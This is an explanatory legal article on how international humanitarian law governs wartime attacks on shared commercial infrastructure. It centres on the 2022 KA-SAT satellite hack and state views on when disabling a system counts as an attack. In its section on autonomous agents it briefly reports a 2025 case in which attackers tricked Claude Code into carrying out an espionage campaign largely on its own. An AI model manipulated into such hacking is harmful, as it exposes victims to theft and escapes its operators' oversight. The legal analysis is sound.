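# Wartime attacks on commercial dual-use infrastructure, autonomous AI and international law

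## The legal rules and the four questions they ask of an attack

Satellite networks, telephone networks and cloud data centres carry military and civilian traffic over the same equipment, much of it owned by private companies. Lawyers call anything that serves soldiers and civilians at the same time a dual-use object, but the term creates no legal category. When a warring state attacks such an object, whether with a drone or malicious code, the lawfulness of the attack depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main rules on attacks took treaty form in 1977, before armies rented commercial cloud computing. States have since had to apply them to events such as the 2022 cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon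 data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

### When the law applies, and to whom

Apart from a few peacetime duties, such as training soldiers in the rules, IHL applies only during armed conflict. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*, an international armed conflict exists when one state resorts to armed force against another. A non-international armed conflict is fought between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups, and the fighting must reach a certain intensity. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts on the ground.

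Most hostile activity on computer networks therefore falls outside IHL. Pouw and Pijpers, two Dutch officers who teach military law and cyber operations, assume in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime, when human rights law and other branches of international law govern them. A state that breaks into a foreign bank's servers in peacetime may well be acting unlawfully, but the law of targeting does not apply to it. If the two states are at war and the intrusion is part of the fighting, IHL applies.

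IHL applies once fighting has begun, and it imposes the same duties on both sides, whoever started the war. A separate body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may do so only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the Security Council. IHL treats both sides equally because nearly every government at war believes itself the injured party, so looser limits for the injured party would in practice loosen them for everyone. The civilians on either side also did not choose the war.

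The Gulf strikes illustrate the separation between the UN Charter's rules on resorting to force and IHL. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched drones and missiles at several neighbouring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, takes the view that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain opened an international armed conflict with each of them. It sets aside whether Iran had any right to use force there as irrelevant to its subject. An Iranian strike could comply with IHL even if it breached the Charter, and a state acting in lawful self-defence can still violate IHL.

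No one seriously disputes in public that IHL applies to cyber operations in wartime. Biggio and Kastelic's *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (2026), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the agreement from a 2013 report in which government experts accepted that international law applies to states' use of information technology. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published national positions on the subject, 32 of which included some interpretation of IHL. States have been much slower to agree on particulars. Biller, a specialist in cyber law at the United States Air Force Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that states keep affirming the law but decline to spell it out because they value the freedom that vagueness leaves them.

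### Treaty, custom and expert opinion

The central text is Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. As a treaty, it binds the states that have joined it, and 175 had done so by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine have joined. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign.

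Those three states are still bound, because the core rules on attacks are also customary law. Custom arises when states consistently follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*), and it binds all states, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Just Security therefore judges the Iranian strikes by the customary rules. It finds much the same rules in the United States Department of Defense's law of war manual, which accepts the Protocol's definition of a lawful target. So it usually does not matter whether an attacker joined the treaty, though it can when a non-party accepts the general rule but rejects a particular reading of it.

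Two other authorities come up constantly in this field, though neither can make law. The first is the ICRC. An international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent asked it to study customary IHL, and the resulting study, published in 2005, sets out 161 rules with commentary. Courts, armies and scholars use the study heavily, but it is evidence of custom, which a state may contest. Dahl (2026), a former Judge Advocate General of the Norwegian armed forces, recalls in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law* that not everyone approved of the study. He links some of the criticism to the gap that opened between the United States and its allies after Washington decided not to ratify the Protocol. The ICRC also wrote a short summary of the rules for the public, and notes that this summary lacks the authority of a legal instrument.

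The second is the *Tallinn Manual*, a book of rules with commentary on how international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia sponsored it after the 2007 cyberattacks on that country. The first edition appeared in 2013, and a much larger one, written by nineteen experts, followed in 2017. The manual is not binding, and the CCDCOE stresses that it gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state.

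Dahl traces the legal weight of such a manual to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which allows the court to consult the teachings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. A manual on which many experts agree will be considered on that basis, and if states adopt its rules in their own practice, those rules may become customary law. A manual can also have more influence on military operations than its formal status suggests. An officer who served in the air operations centre during the 2011 Libya campaign told Dahl that a comparable manual, on air and missile warfare, "was our bible."

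States are free to disagree with the manual, and in 2019 France expressly did so on what an attacker must presume when it is in doubt whether a civilian object is being used for military purposes. The CCDCOE's online toolkit reproduces France's position under *Military objectives*. Such statements by states carry more weight than the manual. Liivoja, an Australian law professor, writes in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that their exact legal weight is unsettled, but that they at least help to interpret the treaty and serve as evidence of customary law. The CCDCOE launched a revision of the manual in 2021, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, which is meant to take account of them.

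### Four questions about a bridge

Suppose two states are at war and a road bridge lies thirty kilometres behind the front. Army lorries carry ammunition over it, mostly after dark, and several thousand people drive over it to work. Whether the enemy may lawfully bomb it depends on four questions.

*Is the operation an attack?* Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Bombing a bridge is an attack, but photographing it from a drone or driving a convoy across it is not, although both are military operations. Most of the targeting rules apply only to attacks. In other military operations, a less demanding duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies, and lawyers disagree about what else does. Whether an operation is an attack is usually easy to decide for bombing, but it is often the hardest of the four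 questions for cyber operations, which can stop a system from working without breaking anything. States disagree about whether that is violence under Article 49.

*Is the target a military objective?* Article 52 sets a two-part test, and an object must pass both parts. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The bridge passes the first part through use, because ammunition lorries cross it. Plans to send lorries over it next week could satisfy the first part through purpose, which here means intended future use. The second part depends on the state of the war. If the front has moved two hundred kilometres away and the army no longer needs the road, wrecking the bridge offers no definite military advantage, so the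 bridge is again a civilian object that nobody may attack.

The law is binary, as Just Security puts it, so a bridge that is a military objective does not gain partial protection because commuters also use it. While it is a military objective, the enemy may aim at it, subject to the rules that follow. The ICRC and the United States disagree on whether the purely civilian parts of such an object should still count in the later proportionality assessment. If the object is not a military objective, the inquiry ends, because no advantage, however large, can justify directing an attack against a civilian object.

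*Would the civilian harm be excessive?* The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental deaths and injuries among civilians and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. A commander who reasonably expected an empty bridge has not broken the rule if a bus turns up, and one who expected a full bridge is not excused if it happens to be empty. At eight in the morning the bridge might hold sixty people. Many military lawyers would find their deaths lawful if the bridge carries the only supply road to an armoured division about to attack, but hardly any would if it only saves a single platoon a short detour. There is no exchange rate between lives and military advantage, in law or elsewhere. Indirect harm is harder to forecast. For example, a water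 main under the roadway may feed a hospital, and the ICRC holds that an attacker must count such knock-on harm so far as it is reasonably foreseeable.

*Were feasible precautions taken?* Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, to warn the population where circumstances permit, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means possible in practice, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. The defender has duties too, and should keep its ammunition away from the commuters if it can, for example by sending the lorries over another crossing.

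An attack can pass the third question and still fail the fourth. Suppose the attacker bombs the bridge at eight in the morning and kills sixty people, and the advantage is great enough that sixty deaths are not excessive. The attack was still unlawful if the attacker could have bombed at three in the morning, with two people on the bridge, and cut the same road just as well. The four questions are an order of analysis more than a timetable. In practice the staff must start on precautions first, since they have to verify the target to find out whether the lorries use the bridge at all.

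### Why armies and civilians share commercial systems

Armies and civilians share bridges because building a second one for the army would make little sense, and they share commercial networks for much the same reason. Companies have already put up the satellites, laid the cables and built the data centres, so an army can get a working service sooner by buying capacity than by building its own. In some fields the companies' technology is also ahead of the state's. According to Just Security, the Israeli military relied on Amazon's cloud because the company's artificial intelligence tools offered considerably more than the government's own systems. Just Security also describes how an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian telephone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. In the United States, Amazon, Microsoft, Google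 and Oracle share a Pentagon contract for "mission-critical" cloud services.

Armies also want computing power near the fighting, because data take time to travel and the delay can cripple software that helps to direct fast-moving operations. That may lead them to use ordinary commercial data centres in the region. But American rules generally keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. It is not publicly known whether any army was using the data centres that Iran struck.

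It is harder to see who uses a data centre than who uses a bridge, where an observer can watch the lorries. A cloud provider uses software to divide each machine among many customers, moves their work around, and keeps copies of data at several sites so that losing one does not interrupt the service. A military customer's files may have no fixed location, and a data centre that runs an army's planning tools looks from outside like one that runs a food-delivery service. This makes it harder to answer the second question, about what the target is used for, and the third, because the attacker can seldom list who else depends on the building.

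### Scripts, assistants and agents

Software has also changed how attacks are carried out, and the change that matters for the law is in who chooses the steps of a cyber operation and when.

Scripted malware carries out choices that a programmer made in advance. Stuxnet, the code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, spread from machine to machine by itself, looked for one particular type of Siemens control software, and did damage only where it found that software. Nobody steered it once it was inside, but it was not an agent in the sense that matters here, because it followed instructions people had written beforehand. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which adapts the car industry's scale of driving automation to computer security, puts scripted exploits near the bottom of its six levels for the same reason.

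Artificial intelligence may instead assist a human operator by looking for weak points, drafting code, ranking possible targets, or estimating which civilian services depend on a network. The operator decides what to do with the results. Pouw and Pijpers class such tools as decision support. The advice may be wrong, and a tired operator may trust it too readily, but a person sees each step before it happens.

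An autonomous agent is AI software that, once released, chooses and carries out the steps itself. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* distinguishes agents from ordinary automation by their decision authority. Ordinary automation executes actions that people approved beforehand, while an agent weighs the context and picks among several permissible responses. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarises a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's Claude Code tool into carrying out an espionage campaign. People picked the targets, but the software found vulnerabilities, wrote its own code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, all with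 little human supervision. None of the four questions arose because this was spying outside any armed conflict.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates it from capability, which is how well a system performs, and adds that most agents are not fully autonomous. A highly capable system may still need permission for every step. An agent that chooses its own route through a network counts as autonomous here even if a commander set the goal, named the target and can switch it off.

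The duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. Those who release a script can, at least in principle, ask the four questions about every line of it, and an operator using an AI assistant can ask them again at each step. A commander who releases an autonomous agent has to answer them before anyone knows what the steps will be. This is rather like ordering a demolition team to cut the enemy's supply road and letting the team choose the bridge, the time and the size of the charge. Commanders have long given such orders, but the members of a demolition team are soldiers with legal duties of their own, and an AI agent has no such duties.

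## The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked homes, businesses and some government offices to the internet through the commercial satellite KA-SAT. People broke into a company network and sent out a program that followed preset instructions, with no autonomous agent involved. The attack is still a useful test of the four questions because soldiers and civilians shared the network and much of what happened is public. Some facts remain in dispute, and a few of them bear directly on the legal answers.

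### The network and its owners

KA-SAT is a geostationary satellite that has carried broadband since 2011, mostly to places that cables do not reach. Each customer has a dish and a modem, and operators on the ground configure the modems remotely. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, said the network served between 110,000 and 120,000 modems at the time of the attack (CyberScoop, *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*).

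According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the company completed its purchase of the network from the European operator Eutelsat only in April 2021, and Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, still ran the ground side under a transition agreement. Independent distributors sold the service, so Viasat often did not know who the users were.

### The morning of 24 February

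Viasat published its report on 30 March 2022. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind Ukrainian time. At about 0302, operators detected heavy malicious traffic from several modems inside Ukraine. This was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests so that legitimate users cannot get through. Staff forced the modems off the network, but others took their place over the next several hours. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems slowly fell. From about 0415, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

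Investigators traced the mass failure to an intrusion on the ground. The attacker entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to an internal network from outside, then reached the part of the network that manages modems and sent commands to many of them at once. Viasat calls these commands "legitimate" because the system accepted them as ordinary management instructions. They overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which holds a device's software when the power is off, so the modems could not join the network. Viasat found no damage to the satellite or its ground stations and no sign that anyone had read customers' data. It believed the purpose was to interrupt service.

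All the disabled modems belonged to one consumer-oriented partition of the network. Aircraft and the government customers whom Viasat managed directly used other partitions and kept their service.

Western officials say the attack came an hour before the invasion, and MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) repeats this timing. The timeline compiled by Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents instead puts the first missile strikes at 0200 UTC, an hour before the malicious traffic began. IHL applied either way, because Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014.

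### AcidRain

Viasat did not explain in its report how ordinary management commands could wreck so many modems. A day later Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, proposed an answer in *AcidRain*. They described a program that someone in Italy had uploaded on 15 March to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. It was a wiper, malware that erases data. If AcidRain has full privileges on a device, it first overwrites and deletes the files in non-standard folders. It then tries the numbered names that modems and routers commonly give to their storage, one after another, and overwrites or erases whatever it reaches. Finally it restarts the device, which no longer has the software it needs to run.

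The researchers suggested that the attackers had pushed this program to the modems through the management system. Viasat then told journalists that the analysis was consistent with its own findings and that a management command had run the destructive program.

Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen also found similarities with a component of VPNFilter, earlier malware that the United States had attributed to the Russian government. They had only medium confidence in the connection, because much of the shared code came from a standard library. The United States, Britain, the European Union and others attributed the KA-SAT attack to Russia in May 2022. Russia routinely denies conducting such operations.

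AcidRain was much less selective than Stuxnet. None of the functions the researchers describe checks a modem's owner, country or model, so the attackers could select targets only by choosing which modems received the program. Kerttunen and colleagues suggest that the attackers may have kept the effects reversible to avoid escalation, but the code offers little support for this. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen thought AcidRain's developers either did not know the modems' software well or wanted a tool they could reuse elsewhere.

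### The second attack

Colaluca gave a fuller account in August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, alongside Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the intruders first tried to log in to a management centre in Turin at 5 p.m. local time on 23 February (6 p.m. in Ukraine, the time CyberScoop gives), and got in after several failures. They used one server to see how many modems were online and another, which delivered software updates, to send out the wiper. It disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems.

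The attackers then tried to stop the network from recovering. They flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes so that disconnected modems could not reconnect. When Colaluca's team blocked the flood, the attackers used detailed knowledge of the network's protocols to keep particular terminals offline. He said the attackers seemed to have "specific targets in mind". According to CyberScoop, the company could not establish exactly which terminals these were. The Record reports that Colaluca linked most of the affected modems to certain regions, customer groups and functions, but declined to be more precise. The follow-up attacks lasted many weeks, according to the abstract in Black Hat's *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack* (2023).

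The two accounts differ on when the flood of traffic began, with the 2022 report placing it more than an hour before the mass failure and The Record placing a flood after it. Both may be right, since Saunders and Colaluca mention several distinct network attacks in *Defending KA-SAT*. Gregory Falco, an outside researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Valentino of *Aerospace America* that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for a flood, because a wiped modem cannot transmit anything. But on Viasat's timeline the traffic began before most modems failed, and it need not have come from the wiped ones. Colaluca's figures, which came later, also make Falco's doubt harder to sustain.

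In 2023, Viasat still did not know how the attackers had gained access to the VPN. It had ruled out default passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

This later stage matters for the law of precautions because it suggests that the attackers could, at least by then, target individual terminals. It is unclear from public accounts whether they could have done so from the start and spared other users.

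### Who lost service

Viasat reported in 2022 that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites the EU Agency for Cybersecurity's count of at least 27,000 affected devices. By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors, but that figure excludes modems that recovered through updates sent by satellite. Colaluca's estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 is probably the best for the total, and amounts to between a third and two fifths of the network.

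Most active modems in Ukraine failed, yet most of the customers who lost service lived in other countries. In France, almost 9,000 subscribers of the provider Nordnet went offline, according to the European Commission's *Massive Cyber-attack on Satellites* (2022). The CyberPeace Institute (2022) adds that about a third of another provider's 40,000 subscribers lost service in Germany, France, Hungary, Greece, Italy and Poland. These two providers alone account for about 22,000 affected customers in states that were not parties to the conflict. Viasat said it had fully stabilised the network within several days, but this did not restore every customer's connection. Some customers waited more than two weeks for service to return, and thousands were still offline in May.

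The harm to Ukrainian civilians is less well documented. The CyberPeace Institute describes people unable to get reliable information from their government during the invasion, but gives no numbers. A 2025 ENISA report, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA Report Warns of Rising Cyber Risks to Orbital Infrastructure* (2025), also lists emergency services among the functions disrupted. Neither the CyberPeace Institute nor Kerttunen and colleagues record any disruption to emergency services, so the evidence for this most serious kind of knock-on harm is thin.

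The best-known civilian effect was on wind power. *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (Reuters, 2022), published four days after the attack, reported that the German manufacturer Enercon had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Most later accounts place all of them in Germany, though Enercon said they were in central Europe. The turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce their output through a separate link, and a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Power Technology, expected no effect on grid stability. Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines by 19 April by replacing hardware or moving wind farms to mobile networks, according to its statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

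Colaluca told the Black Hat audience that a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us". If the network's owner did not know, the attackers may not have known either, which bears on how much of the harm they could have foreseen.

### Whether the modems were broken

Viasat reported that the attack left the modems physically intact, with no damage to any electronic component, and that a factory reset would fully restore them. Other accounts describe more laborious repairs. A Viasat official told Pearson, Satter and colleagues, reporting in March 2022, that a technician would have to reprogram most of the modems on site or at a repair depot, and that some would need replacing. Jaroslav Stritecky, who runs a Czech telecommunications company, told the same reporters that the status lights on affected modems would not turn on at all. In May, Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of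 cybersecurity, said the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out," in an interview reported in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*.

These accounts can largely be reconciled. Viasat's chair, Mark Dankberg, said in March that most of the failed modems needed replacing but that the company could refurbish them, according to WIRED's *A mysterious satellite hack has victims far beyond Ukraine* (2022). Ruben Santamarta, a Spanish security researcher, took apart an affected modem and told Valentino that its main memory held only "garbage". The circuits had survived, but ordinary customers could not restore the lost software. Viasat sent out new modems because that was the quickest way to restore service, so the shipments do not prove that the old ones were beyond repair. But The Record reports, without giving a reason, that thousands of modems never came back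 into operation.

People can also choose words that serve their interests. Bateman (2022) notes in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that companies hit by an attack may want to play down its effects, and that Western governments have concerns of their own. Joyce was speaking on the day his government blamed Russia for the attack. States disagree about whether an erased but repairable modem counts as damaged, which is one reason they differ on what an attack is.

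### What the Ukrainian military lost

Viasat's statement that government users were unaffected covered only those it managed directly. Pearson and colleagues found contracts on ProZorro, Ukraine's public procurement platform, showing that the country's military and security services had bought communications systems that ran over Viasat's network. WIRED found purchases by the police and by the state agency responsible for secure communications. Such buyers could go through distributors, which would put their modems in the consumer partition with households' modems. The contracts are therefore consistent with Viasat's statement.

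The contracts establish that the armed forces used KA-SAT, and the network's status as a military objective depends on that use. They do not show how many military modems were online that morning, or how many the attackers disabled. Not every government purchase was military. One set of documents concerned more than 12,000 satellite connection points that Ukraine used to monitor voting in its 2012 elections.

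The effect on the fighting is even harder to determine. On 15 March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Bing and Satter (2022) were among many who repeated the remark, in *Hackers who crippled Viasat modems in Ukraine are still active*. Most readers took it to mean military communications, and MIT Technology Review stated that the army had relied on Viasat for command and control.

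Months later Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that this was a misunderstanding. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he explains that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, with satellite links as a backup. The land lines kept working, so commanders could still coordinate their forces. Some readers objected that he was retreating from his earlier statement. Zetter checked her recording and found that he had never specified military communications, although he was answering a question about Ukrainian use of satellites.

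A second, stronger objection is that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, and where Russia jammed radio signals a satellite link may have been the only secure one left. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to be huge, and that mobile networks had stayed up. Bateman considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made front-line communications worse, and notes that Ukraine has reasons to present an upbeat picture of the war. Experts cited in his paper disagree widely. Dmitri Alperovitch called the operation "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history", while James Lewis thought it gave Russia no military advantage.

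The legal test depends on the advantage the attacker anticipated, so even a full account of what Ukraine lost would not fully answer the question. Russian planners may have believed that satellite links were vital to Ukrainian command, but there is no public evidence either way. Kerttunen and colleagues raise another possibility, that the attack was meant to force Ukrainian leaders onto land lines, which conventional weapons can easily destroy. In that case, the army's use of land lines would not show that the attack had failed.

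## When disabling a system counts as an attack

The AcidRain malware left KA-SAT modems physically intact but unusable. Whether the people who wiped them had to weigh the harm to civilians beforehand depends on whether the operation counts as an "attack", because the ban on excessive civilian harm and the specific precautions in Article 57 apply only to attacks. If an officer concludes that an operation is not an attack, those rules do not require the officer to consider what tens of thousands of households would lose before cutting them off.

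The question of whether disabling a system counts as an attack comes up often, because most cyber operations cause no physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic find that few recorded operations have caused physical harm. Far more have caused economic loss or stopped critical infrastructure from working.

### The definition

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the ...", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary equates with combat action. This concept is separate from the "armed attack" that entitles a state to use force in self-defence under the UN Charter, and an operation can be one without being the other.

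Lawyers decide whether a cyber operation is an attack by looking at its effects instead of its means. Releasing poison gas over enemy trenches, for example, is plainly an attack, even though nothing explodes. A very literal reader might still conclude that a cyber operation is never an attack, because malicious code involves no violence in the everyday sense. Liivoja arranges the possible readings on a spectrum in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Liivoja knows of nobody who defends the literal view in public, though some states that refuse to discuss the subject may hold it silently.

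Under Rule 92 of the *Tallinn Manual*'s 2017 edition, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual's experts agreed unanimously on this much, and states widely accept it.

An operation that fails can still be an attack, because the test concerns expected effects. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). In April 2022 hackers planted the malware Industroyer2 at a Ukrainian electricity provider to cut power to about two million people, but defenders caught it at the last minute.

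An operation can also count as an attack because of its foreseeable indirect effects. If disabling a power grid will predictably kill patients in intensive care, the operation is an attack even if the grid is undamaged. The CCDCOE's online toolkit page *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the states that have said indirect harm counts. Israel agrees but requires some likelihood of harm and a fairly close causal link. Its example is an operation that brings down an aircraft by cutting the electricity at a military airfield.

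What divides states is the word "damage", and whether a system that has merely stopped working has suffered any.

### Physical damage only

Israel has made the fullest case for the narrowest reading of "attack". Roy Schöndorf of its justice ministry argued in 2020 that physical damage has been part of the concept from the start. Armies at war have always jammed radios, spread propaganda, seized property and detained people, and governments have imposed sanctions. All of these can deprive civilians of things they need, but states have never treated them as attacks or applied the targeting rules to them. Schöndorf saw no sign that a special rule had developed for computers. Engineers can also settle whether the test is met, because Israel treats physical damage as a technical fact that does not depend on how the other side chooses to deal with the loss.

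If only physical damage counts as an attack, armies arguably have a reason to prefer cyber operations to bombs, because switching off a substation carries fewer legal burdens than blowing it up. But they have the same incentive to disable things they could never lawfully bomb. Ireland objected in 2023 that, under this reading, an operation meant to paralyse a civilian electricity, banking or telephone network might escape the essential rules that protect civilians, which it considered inconsistent with the purpose of the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols.

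Biggio and Kastelic place six states on the restrictive side: Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But not all of them clearly require physical damage. Israel and Denmark (2023) do require physical damage or injury, and the CCDCOE adds Peru (2019). The United Kingdom's 2021 test was only whether an operation has the same or similar effects as kinetic action that would be an attack, and Australia (2020) and the Czech Republic (2024) used comparable formulas. Bombing a telephone exchange both wrecks the building and cuts off the telephones, so these formulas leave open whether a cyber operation that only cuts off the telephones has similar effects.

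### Damage that needs new parts

Most of the Tallinn experts also accepted that loss of function can itself be damage if somebody must replace physical components to restore it. This reading is attractive because it stays close to the ordinary sense of the word: a machine that needs a new part is damaged, whether a hammer or a line of code ruined the old one. It also gives lawyers a test they can check, and it leaves jamming and brief outages outside the definition.

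According to Zavorotko, Ukraine's defence ministry is developing an internal Green Paper for Ukrainian units that treats loss of function as an attack when it is serious enough to require new physical components. She sees this as a middle course between a broader reading and the view of most of the Tallinn experts, who she says insisted on physical damage. But according to Liivoja, most of the experts counted the need for new parts as a form of damage, so the ministry has in effect adopted the majority view.

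Zavorotko applies the test to the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. It left roughly 24 million subscribers without service for two days, knocked out bank terminals and the relays for air-raid alerts, and cost close to 100 million dollars by early estimates. She concludes that the operation can plausibly count as an attack. But she lists no components that the company had to replace, and her argument seems to rest on the scale of the disruption, which the Green Paper's test does not measure.

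That points to a weakness in the reading. Identical wipers might hit two makes of modem, one that can be restored from a backup copy of its software and one that needs a new chip. Only the second operation would be an attack, even if the attacker didn't know about the difference and both owners lost the same service. It is also unclear how the reading treats repair without replacement, as when a technician opens a device and reloads its memory.

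New Zealand's 2020 statement can be read in two ways. It refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent and irreversible loss, and so class New Zealand among the states with a restrictive view of what counts as an attack. The CCDCOE lists it among the states that accept that loss of functionality without physical damage can be an attack.

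### Loss of functionality

On the broadest reading, which the ICRC holds, an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack whether the means are kinetic or cyber. The treaty's text gives this some support, because Article 52 refers to neutralising an object as well as destroying it, and an attacker can neutralise an object without breaking it. The purpose of the rules supports it more strongly, because they exist to protect civilians, who are no better off when failed software stops the water pumps than when a broken motor does. In the Lieber Institute's *Military Networks and Cyber Operations in the War in Ukraine* (2022), Harrison Dinniss, a lawyer at the Swedish Defence University, argues that a modem disabled by code is just as unusable as a smashed one.

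Schöndorf's list of lawful wartime practices poses an obvious difficulty for the broad reading. Radio jamming disables a receiver for as long as it lasts, and if every interruption were an attack, armies would have to assess proportionality each time they jammed a frequency. States that hold the broad reading have dealt with this in different ways. In 2019, France counted temporary and reversible effects, but only where the adversary has to do something to restore the system, such as repair equipment, replace a part or reinstall a network. It did not count flooding a propaganda website with traffic to knock it offline, which it compared to jamming a broadcast. Italy (2021) counts disruption to critical infrastructure if it is more than minimal.

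Costa Rica's 2023 definition of an attack is the broadest. It covers any disabling of a computer, system or network, even if reversible, and includes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. Germany's 2021 definition does not require physical damage either, and both countries exclude breaking into a network only to copy data.

Colombia stated in 2025 that operations causing loss of functionality without direct physical damage also qualify as attacks, and that interrupting services to civilians, such as electricity or humanitarian aid deliveries, can count as damage. It added that states still need to work out how long and how serious the loss must be. Slovenia accepts that lost function may qualify if it is "sufficiently devastating in its effects". Biggio and Kastelic date the Slovenian paper to April 2025, while a survey by the NATO cyber centre dates it to 2026.

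### How far states agree

Of the 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their national positions, Biggio and Kastelic count six as restrictive, twelve as expansive and six as undecided. Most of the world's states have not expressed a view. The twelve expansive positions, which attach different conditions, are some evidence of how states understand the treaty, but they are a weak basis for a rule of customary law.

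Some states whose practice matters a great deal are undecided. In 2016 Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, listed factors to consider, including whether the effects are kinetic or non-kinetic and how far they extend, but set no threshold. The article *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* urges the United States to refine its understanding of the threshold, partly because a clear American view would help shape the law. Switzerland (2021) and Sweden (2022) said that "attack" covers at least physical damage and injury, but left open what else it covers. Neither Biggio and Kastelic nor the CCDCOE cites a Russian position on the question.

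Biller sees no convergence during 2025 on whether loss of functionality, corruption of data or denial of access is an attack, and expects states to keep resisting wider protection because they value strategic cyber operations. NATO allies agree more readily on the core definition of an attack. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, of the NATO cyber centre, covering positions up to early 2026. It found that 27 of the 32 allies had stated their positions, individually or through a 2024 European Union declaration, and that they agreed an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury, damage or destruction. This definition repeats Rule 92 and leaves "damage" undefined.

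No new edition of the manual has settled the matter either, because the third has not yet appeared. Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, is also directing the third, according to the University of Reading. Liivoja and the Ukrainian ministry were both still using the 2017 text in September 2026.

### Whether data are objects

A state can reach much the same result as the loss-of-functionality reading by treating data as objects. Everyone agrees that destroying an object is an attack, so deleting data would be an attack even if the computer that held them still worked perfectly. Directing an attack at civilian data would also be prohibited.

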